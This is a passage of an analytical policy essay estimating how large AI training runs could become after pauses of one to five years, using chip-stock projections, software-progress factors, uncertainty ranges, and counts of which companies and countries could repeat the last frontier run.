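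Readers proposed the interwar US Navy as an example of overhang. The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships until 1936 while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built carriers very quickly. One reader, counting a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one, calculated that the American carrier force grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found total tonnage figures that seemed to show overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A writer on naval history then persuaded him that the data were off by as much as a factor of ten in places. Total tonnage also mostly reflects how much a country decides to spend on its navy, and the United States would have built many carriers in a war with Japan even without the treaty.

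Heninger gives three reasons why overhang is rare. First, governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, scientists replaced the temporary 1974 halt to recombinant-DNA experiments with strict guidelines. Second, bans dispel hype, and investors and students go elsewhere. Third, if the paused technology accounts for much of the demand for its own key input, that input stops improving too. He uses nuclear power as a comparison. Its advocates hope lighter regulation would cut costs tenfold, back to 1960s levels, but nobody expects the millionfold drop that would return the industry to its old trend line.

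These are good reasons to doubt that the whole sequence will occur, but they mainly concern whether the pause ends suddenly and whether chips keep arriving. The historical record offers little evidence about what follows if both happen, because hardly any of the technologies he examined were paused by outside forces while their key input kept improving. The one clear case, the jet car, did show a burst of progress. Aircraft makers paid for the improvements in its key input, and customers who use existing models could similarly pay for improvements in AI chips.

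Critics of the post add that a burst is more likely in AI than in cars or ships. Deep learning researchers have often beaten old records soon after getting faster hardware, just by running methods that had previously needed too much compute. Better AI can also help design the next generation, unlike a better car.

### A late start with more chips

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) combines both of Stein-Perlman's models in one equation. Gan considers a developer whose compute doubles every six months and who normally uses half of it to make models more capable. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. Better models also speed up research.

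If the developer starts a year late, its compute is four times as large, so one eighth of it equals the half that it would have used a year earlier. With that eighth, it can follow the original schedule exactly, reaching every milestone twelve months late. Gan calls this the replay identity. If the developer again sets aside half its compute, the remaining three-eighths of the total are free, and he would put them into safety research.

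The developer could also go back to spending half, and research would then run at twice the original speed from the first day. Gan's scenario covers the 18 months from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work. By his equation, the late developer would finish that period in about 11 months and end up about five months behind the original schedule, instead of the twelve it would be behind if it replayed. Developers would thus partly choose how quickly AI returns to its trend, and a government that ended a pause could regulate that speed by limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research.

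The result rests on several assumptions:

- **Compute keeps growing at the same rate whatever the rule.** The chip projections make this doubtful. If the developer's compute grew only 2.5-fold in the year, the late start would need a fifth of it. If growth went on slowing, the share would have to rise every month to keep to the old schedule.
- **The square root is a guess.** Gan chose it as an illustration, and he took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's judgments. If research speed depended less on compute, the developer would recover less of the lost time.
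- **Nothing decays.** The team is intact, and the developer needs no practice runs.
- **The developer follows the rule.** Gan doesn't model cheating or a rival.

### Low, middle and high software factors

The equation from Whitfill and colleagues can turn these considerations into numbers. They take the ratio of λ to β, about 0.95, from Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, but that doesn't give β itself, which needs an assumption. The simplest is β = 1, under which A drops out of the right-hand side and the yearly gain depends only on experiments. If A grows threefold a year when experiment compute grows fourfold, as in recent years, λ has to be about 0.79. That gives:

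Gain in A per year = 1.1 × (experiment compute ÷ its level on the first day)^0.79

The 1.1 is the natural logarithm of 3, so A starts the pause growing at its normal rate of tripling every year. If experiment compute never grows, A instead rises by 1.1 every year, from 1 to 2.1, 3.2 and 4.3. The table shows the total gains for four paths, assuming experiments get a constant share of the world's stock.

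| Experiment compute during the pause | A after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows fourfold a year, as before | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| Follows the power-limited stock (2.3×, 7×, 16×) | 2.6 | 9.6 | 24 |
| Follows the stock with flat additions (1.7×, 2.8×, 3.5×) | 2.4 | 6.6 | 12 |
| Stays at its first-day level | 2.1 | 4.3 | 6.5 |

The AI Futures Model is a useful check on the bottom row. If algorithmic progress ran at half its normal speed of threefold a year, the gain would be 5.2 times after three years and 16 times after five, and progress should be faster than that in the early years of a freeze. The equation gives smaller gains because it leaves out growth in staff. Gains in a real pause may be closer to the equation's results, since talented people would have less reason to join the field.

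The middle software factors are the values in the power-limited row, rounded down to 2.5, 8 and 20. The reduction is larger for longer pauses because developers go longer without testing their ideas at full scale. The low factors are 1.7, 3 and 4.5, based on a normal rate of twofold a year and no growth in experiment compute.

The high factor is the larger of two results. The first assumes a normal rate of sixfold a year, with experiment compute following the power-limited stock, and gives factors of 4, 29 and 108 after one, three and five years. The second ignores experiments and assumes the usual threefold annual gain continues, which gives 3, 27 and 243.

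| Software factor (A) | 1-year pause | 3-year pause | 5-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.7 | 3 | 4.5 |
| **Middle** | **2.5** | **8** | **20** |
| High | 4 | 30 | 240 |

These factors apply to pauses that cap large runs but allow smaller experiments. If a rule sent all compute to outside customers, A would stay much closer to 1. For a freeze on the number of chips, the low factor is appropriate, or the bottom row of the previous table if the normal rate is threefold.

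If algorithms would otherwise have improved threefold a year, then with the middle factors developers would be about two months behind that trend after a one-year pause, 13 months after three years and 27 months after five. Without a pause, algorithmic progress would probably also have slowed along with compute growth, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

The software factor and the growth of the chip stock depend on the same chips and the same investor confidence. A case with few new chips should therefore use the low software factor, and only a case with many should use the high one. Treating their errors as independent will understate the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

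## Calculate the one-, three- and five-year cases

Each case needs its own chip stock and software factor, while the other values in the formula stay fixed. One run uses 4% of the world's stock for 150 days at 30% utilization, and each H100e provides 2×10^15 FLOP per second. With these values, a run gets 3.1×10^26 FLOP for every million H100e in the world.

### Three years with flat additions, line by line

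Suppose a cap on training runs starts on January 1, 2027 and lasts three years. Buyers keep adding 36 million H100e a year, the pace of late 2026, and 18% of the chips retire each year.

| Line | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | | 40 million H100e |
| After one year | 40 × 0.82 + 36 | 69 million |
| After two years | 69 × 0.82 + 36 | 92 million |
| After three years | 92 × 0.82 + 36 | 112 million |
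| Chips in one run | 4% of 112 million | 4.5 million H100e |
| Peak speed | 4.5 million × 2×10^15 | 9.0×10^21 FLOP per second |
| Real speed | 30% of the peak | 2.7×10^21 FLOP per second |
| Length | 150 × 86,400 seconds | 1.3×10^7 seconds |
| **Largest feasible run** | Real speed × length | **3.5×10^28 FLOP** |
| **Physical overhang ratio** | Divided by 2×10^27 | **17** |
| Gain from better algorithms | | 5.5 |
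| **Effective overhang ratio** | 17.4 × 5.5 | **96** |

For flat additions, the experiment equation gives a software factor of 6.6. Reducing this by a sixth to allow for three years without full-scale tests gives 5.5. The same reduction lowered the power-limited case from 9.6 to 8.

The ratio form of the formula gives the same answer. The stock grows 2.8-fold, the share 4.15-fold and the run length 1.5-fold, and the product is 17.4. (The share grows slightly more than fourfold because the last run before the pause used 0.96% of the stock, which the table of starting values rounds to 1%.)

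Only the factor of 2.8 comes from chips that accumulated during the pause. The other factor, 6.2, was already available on the first day, so attributing the full 17 to stockpiled chips overstates their effect sixfold.

At 2.7×10^21 FLOP per second, the developer would use as much compute as the last pre-pause run every nine days. *GATE* treats training as continuous, so the largest run grows each day by whatever compute developers assign to it. Under that assumption, the total doesn't jump on the day a pause ends, but it doubles within nine days and keeps growing. If developers instead release one finished model at the end, the public sees the whole jump at once.

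The first training run after the pause would probably need three months of preparation. Chips arriving in that time would add about 2–9% to the results with flat additions and 10–20% with power-limited growth. The cases use the chip stock on the pause's last day because other errors are much larger.

### Four cases and three lengths

In the first case, buyers want as many chips as they can get, and electric power limits how many are added. In the second, chip additions stay flat from year to year. In the third, a freeze caps the total at 40 million H100e, though new chips can replace old ones. In the fourth, factories stop making training-capable chips on the first day, and existing ones retire at 18% a year.

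| Case | Pause | Stock (million H100e) | Software factor | Largest feasible run (FLOP) | Physical ratio | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues, power-limited | 1 year | 93 | 2.5 | 2.9×10^28 | 14 | 36 |
| | 3 years | 280 | 8 | 8.7×10^28 | 44 | 350 |
| | 5 years | 640 | 20 | 2.0×10^29 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Additions stay flat | 1 year | 69 | 2.3 | 2.1×10^28 | 11 | 25 |
| | 3 years | 112 | 5.5 | 3.5×10^28 | 17 | 96 |
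| | 5 years | 140 | 10 | 4.4×10^28 | 22 | 220 |
| Compute growth frozen | 1 year | 40 | 2.0 | 1.2×10^28 | 6.2 | 12 |
| | 3 years | 40 | 3.6 | 1.2×10^28 | 6.2 | 22 |
| | 5 years | 40 | 5.4 | 1.2×10^28 | 6.2 | 34 |
| Training-capable chips phased out | 1 year | 33 | 1.9 | 1.0×10^28 | 5.1 | 10 |
| | 3 years | 22 | 3.0 | 6.8×10^27 | 3.4 | 10 |
| | 5 years | 15 | 4.0 | 4.6×10^27 | 2.3 | 9 |

The run sizes, ratios and stocks are original calculations, not published estimates, although the stocks start from Epoch AI's sales data. The 4% share, the 150 days and the software factors are judgments, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the results.

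The one-year rows suit the purely American pause that the AI Futures Project describes, and the longer rows suit an international agreement.

The five-year power-limited case is the least certain. Its run needs about 26 million H100e and 11 GW, which is 4% of 270 GW. Epoch AI's design for a distributed run spreads a similar amount of power, 10 GW, over 23 sites, so some company would need to have built a similar network during a pause. If data movement cut utilization to 20%, the run would shrink to 1.3×10^29 FLOP.

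In the phase-out case, the effective ratio stays near ten however long the pause lasts, because better algorithms make up for the lost chips. Algorithms keep improving, but more slowly each year, because experiment compute shrinks along with the chip stock.

After five years of phase-out, someone could still train a model more than twice the size of the last one before the pause. A 150-day run on 4% of the stock would exceed the old record until the stock fell to about 6.4 million H100e. At 18% a year, that would take about nine years, nearly as long as the roughly ten years that the design's supporters think the pause might last.

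The phase-out also depends on how quickly factories switch. If they take a year to switch and deliver 36 million ordinary chips in the meantime, the stock is 69 million after one year, 46 million after three and 31 million after five. The physical ratios become 11, 7 and 5, about twice those in the table.

### Compared with the run nobody trained

If there were no pause and the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach 1×10^28 FLOP after one year, 2.5×10^29 after three and 6×10^30 after five. The five-year figure is impossible on these assumptions, because it would take 800 million H100e for 150 days and the world would have only 640 million.

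The trend also seems likely to slow earlier than that. Epoch AI finds that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that this contribution may end after 2027. Without it, fivefold growth becomes about 2.9-fold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts slower growth because bigger sites take longer to build. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a model 100 times larger every two years would require developers to expand capacity tenfold a year, which he called unrealistic.

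Suppose training compute grows fivefold in the first year and 2.9-fold in each later year. The run reaches 8.6×10^28 FLOP after three years, almost exactly what 4% of the power-limited chip stock could do in 150 days. After five years it reaches 7×10^29 FLOP, which would take 15% of the world's chips. A cautious estimate uses the smaller of this trend and the 4% limit, which gives 1×10^28, 9×10^28 and 2×10^29 FLOP after one, three and five years. For algorithms, it uses gains of 2.6, 9.6 and 24 times over the same periods, calculated from the experiment equation with research compute growing in line with the power-limited stock.

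| Effective size of the run | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No-pause run ÷ last run before the pause** | **13** | **420** | **2,400** |
| After a pause, power-limited growth ÷ no-pause run | 2.8 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Additions stay flat ÷ no-pause run | 1.9 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Compute growth frozen ÷ no-pause run | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| Training-capable chips phased out ÷ no-pause run | 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.004 |

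If algorithms would have kept improving threefold a year without a pause, then after three years the no-pause run would be 1,200 times the last run, and after five years it would be 24,000 times. The fractions in those two columns would be smaller, those in the five-year column by a factor of ten.

Two of the one-year figures are well above 1 because the run after the pause uses 4% of the world's chips for 150 days, while the trend assumes about 2% for 100 days in January 2028. Pausing didn't speed things up, since a developer that hadn't paused could have used the same share for as long if it had been willing to take compute away from its experiments. With flat additions, a run after the pause that kept to the trend's share and length would reach 7×10^27 FLOP, about three-quarters of the no-pause run. So whether a one-year pause sets developers back depends mainly on what share of the world's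 chips they use afterwards and for how long.

With flat additions, lengthening the pause from one year to five raises the effective overhang ratio from 25 to 220 but lowers the fraction of the no-pause run from 1.9 to 0.09. The overhang ratio rises because it divides a growing stock by a run of fixed size. The fraction falls because the no-pause run would have grown faster than the stock does during the pause. A longer pause therefore leaves a bigger jump at the end and also leaves AI further behind where it would have been.

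Which comparison matters more depends on what makes AI development risky. Gan separates "state hazard", the monthly risk from a model of a given capability existing, from "step hazard", the risk of moving to a stronger one. In his model, step hazard depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. A single 100-fold jump is then no worse in itself than covering the same distance in ten steps, and the risk depends on how much safety research came first.

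AI Impacts worries that a jump skips the intermediate models, from which researchers learn the most useful things. Gan's numerical scenario can't settle this, because it assumes that safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. If researchers learn little about strong models by studying weak ones, the size of the jump matters a great deal.

According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a well-run five-year slowdown could reduce the risk of an AI takeover far more than a ten-year one that paused at a low capability level. A pause that achieved nothing could leave the world worse off, partly because there might be more compute afterwards. Neither ratio measures how people used the time.

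### Putting a range on the result

Errors in the inputs multiply, so a "times or divided by" range suits the result better than "plus or minus". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), for example, forecasts that 81 models will have used more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. The low end is 81 divided by about 1.8 and the high end is 81 multiplied by about 1.8, so 81 is below the interval's midpoint of about 97.

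To combine several such ranges:

1. Divide the high end of each range by the low end and take the square root. This gives a factor either way. For the share, 9% ÷ 2% = 4.5, and the square root is 2.1.
2. Take the logarithm of each factor and square it.
3. Add up the squares, take the square root, and undo the logarithm.

The example below assumes a pause that caps training runs but doesn't restrict chip sales. Because nobody knows how demand will react, growth in the chip stock ranges from flat additions to the top of the power-limited range. The example also assumes that every range is a 90% interval, although several are only judgments.

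| Input | Range | Factor either way | Part of the uncertainty, 1 year | Part, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the last run | 5×10^26 to 6×10^27 FLOP | 3.5 | **57%** | 20% |
| Share of the stock in one run | 2–9% | 2.1 | 21% | 7% |
| Run length | 100–260 days | 1.6 | 9% | 3% |
| Software factor | 1.7–4 (1 year), 4.5–240 (5 years) | 1.5, then 7.3 | 7% | **52%** |
| Utilization | 20–35% | 1.3 | 3% | 1% |
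| Starting stock | 30–50 million H100e | 1.3 | 2% | 1% |
| Growth of the stock | 1.7–2.3× (1 year), 3.5–30× (5 years) | 1.2, then 2.9 | 1% | 15% |

The middle estimates lie halfway, on the logarithmic scale, between the flat and power-limited cases.

| Pause | Middle effective ratio | If all errors are independent | If chips and software err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | 6 to 150 | 6 to 160 |
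| 3 years | 180 | 25 to 1,400 | 20 to 1,800 |
| 5 years | 660 | 40 to 10,000 | 20 to 20,000 |

Chip orders and algorithmic progress depend on the same investors and the same hardware, so the last column links the two inputs by adding their logarithms before squaring. The truth is probably somewhere between the two columns.

For a one-year pause, the biggest unknown is the size of developers' last training run. If developers disclosed it to a government, the interval would narrow from 6–150 to about 10–90. For a five-year pause, the same disclosure would narrow the interval only from a factor of 16 either way to a factor of 12, because most of the uncertainty comes from how fast algorithms would improve.

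The largest feasible run in FLOP is much easier for a regulator to estimate than the ratio, because it doesn't depend on the size of the last run or on algorithms. After one year it is about 2.5×10^28, with an interval of 0.9×10^28 to 6.6×10^28.

A simulation can also produce the interval, and it can handle complications that multiplying ranges by hand can't. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the ratio, and repeats this 10,000 times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results give the interval. The same random number for investors' confidence can affect both chip orders and the software factor, and the program can discard any draw that needs more power than the world has.

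The range for the share may be too narrow for long pauses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At those rates, a company's share of the world's stock would grow by a third each year and be 4.2 times as large after five years. OpenAI can't sustain this for long, since its share would rise from about 17% at the start of 2027 to more than 70% five years later. But two or three such years would make 9%, the top of the range, easy to reach.

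### Common errors

Each error in the table changes one step of a correct calculation. Unless otherwise noted in the row, that calculation covers three years with flat additions.

| Error | Physical or effective ratio | Correct | With the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating additions as the stock | Physical | 17 | 6 |
| Counting better chips twice | Physical | 17 | 38 |
| Giving one actor the whole world's stock | Physical | 17 | 430 |
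| Extending growth past available power (5 years, 2.5-fold a year) | Physical | 100 | 540 |
| Full-speed software progress when the rule stops experiments | Effective | about 17 | 470 |
| Mixing 8-bit and 16-bit speeds | Physical | 17 | 35 |

The stock grows from 40 million H100e even when annual additions stay flat, because 36 million new H100e enter service each year. That is still twice as many as retire in the third year.

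A stock measured in H100e already includes the speed of newer chips, because a faster chip counts as more H100e. Adding another 30% a year for hardware progress counts that improvement twice and inflates the result 2.2-fold over three years. The extra factor is right only if the stock is a plain count of chips or the calculation starts from dollars.

**Assuming one actor has all the chips** makes the run 25 times too large. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and they rent much of it out. The top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI is about 2.2 million H100e, roughly 14% of the chips then working, and OpenAI needed most of those for other things. People make this error because the 112 million H100e the world will have is an easier figure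 to find than the 4.5 million one developer could gather.

A projected stock can be checked quickly against the power limit by multiplying it by the power per chip and comparing the result with a forecast of grid capacity. The unlimited path fails this test at five years, when it needs about 1,200 GW. The test doesn't reveal the error at one year, because the two paths are still the same.

If software keeps improving threefold a year, it multiplies effective compute by 27 over three years. That is an overestimate if the rule sends every chip to outside customers, because hardly any experiments run. The software factor should then stay much closer to 1, and the effective ratio near the physical one. Under a freeze on compute, the overestimate is smaller at first but grows from about 1.5-fold after one year to 45-fold after five.

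*GATE* puts an H100 at around 10^15 FLOP per second, its 16-bit speed, so the compute of a run sized from that figure can't be meaningfully divided by the compute of a run sized from the 8-bit speed.

Errors can also cancel. Someone who keeps the stock flat and counts hardware progress twice gets a physical ratio of 14, close enough to 17 to seem correct. Comparing the intermediate steps (the stock, the chips in one run and the power they draw) catches errors that comparing only the final answers would miss.

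### Published estimates

Nobody seems to have published an overhang ratio calculated this way. The AI Impacts post on other technologies uses a five-year ban to describe the worry and predicts training with "significantly more compute" afterwards, but gives no number.

The closest comparison is Forethought's estimate that compute in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario would grow about 100-fold in three years. Growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year gives about 126-fold. The stock in the table grows only sevenfold in three years under a power limit and 14-fold without one. Unlike the table, the scenario assumes a pause that begins around 2030, when superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and an economy that comes to include billions of robots that can build chip factories. *AI 2040* is also a recommendation, not a prediction. The 126-fold figure covers only stock growth, so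 multiplying it by this section's factor of 6.2 for a larger share and longer run would give a physical ratio of about 780.

Under Forethought's rule, ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. Applied to the stocks in the table, the rule gives a speedup of about 4 after three years of power-limited growth and about 2 with flat additions, compared with Forethought's 25. A reader objected to this conversion from compute to speed, arguing that some work has to happen in sequence. If a test takes a week, no amount of compute will produce the first round of results in a day. The objection matters most for Forethought's largest figure, a 600-fold speedup by 2040, and much less for a speedup of 2.

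Other published forecasts of the compute stock or the largest training run without a pause provide a check on the power-limited case. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's, projects that growth in the world's AI compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the machines that print chips are scarce. If the slowdown is smooth, which the forecast doesn't state, the stock grows 2.2-fold in one year, 7-fold in three and 12.5-fold in five. The power-limited path gives 2.3, 7 and 16. These results are close even though the two calculations have different bottlenecks, but both use some of the same chip data.

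The same forecast cites a 2025 AI Futures Project estimate of 435 GW of AI compute by 2030, which it describes as somewhat too high. The power-limited path reaches 225 GW at the end of 2030.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, if chip manufacturing were the only constraint, the largest training run could reach 9×10^29 FLOP by 2030 on 100 million H100e, with a range of 1×10^29 to 5×10^30. The table's five-year figure of 2×10^29, for January 2032, is near the bottom of that range. Most of the difference comes from the number of chips, which is 26 million in the table. Epoch AI accounted for several competing labs and for chips that serve customers, but still assumed that one developer could get about four times as many chips as the table's 4% share provides. With a 15% share, the table's run would be about 7×10^29 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

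## Count who could carry out such a run

After a three-year pause in which chips keep arriving, the largest feasible run is 17 to 44 times the size of the last one before the pause. Perhaps one company could carry it out, or perhaps twenty. The number matters because a government can inspect the sites of a handful of developers, but not those of several hundred.

The number of actors who could repeat the last run before the pause grows quickly as algorithms improve, while the number who could carry out the new largest run hardly changes. The two groups need separate counts, and both counts depend on what qualifies as "having" chips.

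### Owning, renting and controlling chips

Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle's combined share of the world's AI chips had risen to 71% by the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that was in its own TPUs.

These shares are rough. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's remarks that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue, then divides that half using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. Epoch AI can't identify the owners of a significant minority of the world's chips. The big companies' share may also have stopped growing, at least in Nvidia chips, since Nvidia said that its other customers led the growth in the quarter to January 2026.

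Counting users of compute gives a different list. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, and what share that was of the 16 million H100e then working.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of the working stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
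| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they used 6.1 million H100e, or 38%. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The estimate for OpenAI is more certain than most because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which rose from 0.2 to 1.9 GW over the same period. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain because outsiders can't see how Google and Meta divide their fleets between AI research and other uses.

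OpenAI rents its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Adding the owners' chips to the users' chips would therefore count many of them twice. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 and Anthropic uses it, according to Epoch AI.

Actors that appear on neither list could also rent compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent commercially. A company with money but no data center could use some of that capacity.

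Neither the owner nor the renter of chips has full control over what they do. A cloud company can't easily take back chips it has promised to a customer, and a government can forbid the rental altogether. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted some of these rentals. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, data centers outside the United States now need a license to give Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Existing providers have ninety days to get one.

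Governments have the most control over chips on their own territory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, with the remaining 18% spread across all other countries. Perhaps only two governments, then, could seize enough chips for a frontier run, though more companies could carry one out.

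### China's compute

Estimates of China's compute differ mainly in what they include. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is another 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated 4.6 million for 2026 and projected 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian press account. The 4.6 million would be about 11% of the world's stock at the start of 2027.

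The American restriction on chip rentals makes the 2027 projection doubtful. ChinaTalk now estimates that rented chips abroad provide a fifth of China's compute. The Institute for Progress puts the share at nearly a quarter, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, and an analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* puts it at 30%. Rented chips make up a larger share of the compute China can use for its most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100e.

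The restriction will probably reduce the number of Chinese companies near the frontier more than it reduces China's total compute. Mint reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and priority access to the best domestic ones. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have neither. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the company's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute.

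Chip exports, by contrast, could quickly narrow the US lead over China in compute. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Washington then allowed sales, but Beijing has in effect blocked the imports to help Chinese chipmakers, according to Mint. Either government could reverse its policy during a multi-year pause.

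China's own factories are a slower route. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if smugglers brought in ten times Huawei's domestic memory supply, its output in 2028 would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware notes that China can build the shell of a one-gigawatt data center much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

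Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e, which Epoch AI put at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in early November. Colossus 2 has since grown, so the figure is now between 5% and 6%. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI expects the site to reach 104,000 H100e in late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

At 30% utilization, a site with 104,000 H100e would take about a year to match the 2×10^27 FLOP assumed here for the largest run before the pause. If algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient during a one-year pause, the same site could match that run's results in about 150 days. Huawei's chips may not reach 30% utilization because their software is prone to malfunction, according to the Institute for Progress. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, so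 that model should provide evidence of how well they work.

China's models are closer to the frontier than you would expect from its chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones. The larger figure starts from an Institute for Progress calculation that leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. In that calculation, distillation from American models closes about half of the gap. ChinaTalk thinks following helps slightly more than that, because companies that wait a few months can also buy the same training data for much less.

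If only the United States paused, Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models and might close most of the gap at about their usual speed. To go further, they would depend on their own experiments and chips. Counting actors by compute alone therefore understates how soon Chinese companies would match a paused frontier, and is less informative about who would pass it.

### How better chips and algorithms spread capacity

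Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper computing and better algorithms. The "access effect" lets more actors train a model to a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" lets each actor reach a higher level than before. The actors who spend the most on compute therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and everyone else reaches them later. That delay gives governments and developers some time to find out what a new model can do before many others have one like it.

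A cap on training runs limits the performance effect but not the access effect. Suppose algorithms become eight times as efficient during a three-year cap set at the size of the last frontier run. A company that could afford only an eighth of that run can then match the frontier from three years earlier without breaking the rule. The leaders are still ahead of it, but by less than they would have been without a pause.

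When the pause ends, the leaders again train with far more chips than anyone else, so the performance effect returns all at once and a single run reopens the gap that the pause had narrowed between them and smaller companies. Their lead is then as large as their advantage in compute.

The access effect depends on whether new algorithms spread. If the leaders found an eightfold gain and kept it secret, a follower would need up to eight times as many chips as the leaders to match the old frontier. Complete secrecy seems unlikely over several years, because researchers change jobs, publish and talk, and followers can distill from existing models.

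### Counting models above a fixed size

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) takes a different approach, projecting how many notable models will be trained with more than a given number of FLOP. The method extrapolates the size of each year's largest training run from spending, chip price-performance and run length. It then assumes that the other runs are distributed below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010, and draws the year's models from that distribution. Each new training run counts once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which was built from V3, count as one model.

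| Start of | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP, median projection |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 |
| 2027 | 30 |
| 2028 | 80 |
| 2030 | more than 200 |

Epoch AI's low scenario gives about 10 models at the start of 2027, and its high scenario gives about 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 81 such models by the end of 2028, about a year later than the median.

Without published compute figures, nobody can check the median directly against 2026. Developers certainly had enough hardware. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 19,000 H100e for 100 days, which is around 3% of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the table of users, had at the end of 2025. The same run would take less than a month at Horinger. The median needs about 20 new runs during 2026, or two each from ten developers, which is believable with five American developers and at least as many serious Chinese ones.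 But a developer with enough chips for a run may not have made one.

The low scenario looks less believable. It assumes that spending on the hardware for one run levels off, reaching only $30 billion by 2030, and that only one or two developers spend even that much. Colossus 2 alone already holds about $25 billion of chips at the B300's price, although its owner may not use the whole site for a single run.

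The projection assumes no pause, but a cap set at the size of the last run, 2×10^27 FLOP, would still allow most of these models, since 10^26 FLOP is a twentieth of that. The middle estimate of software progress over five years is a factor of 20, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in January 2032 would match the last run before the pause. Dozens of developers may have trained models of that size by then, and those with the newest algorithms could match the old frontier.

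### Who could repeat the last run?

The following steps count the actors more directly.

1. Take the size of the last run before the pause, 2×10^27 FLOP.
2. Divide it by the gain from better algorithms since then.
3. Divide the result by 7.8×10^21, the FLOP that one H100e completes in 150 days at 30% utilization. This gives the number of chips in the run.
4. Multiply by four, because a developer would probably put only about a quarter of its fleet into one run.
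5. Count the actors that own or rent at least that many chips.

On the first day of the pause, no gain has yet reduced the compute needed, so the run takes about 260,000 H100e and the actor needs about 1 million, or 2.6% of the world's stock. A year earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had more than 1 million, and Meta had slightly less. SpaceXAI has 1.5 million H100e in Colossus 2 but rents some of its capacity to others, including Anthropic and Google. About five actors could therefore carry out the run at the start of the pause.

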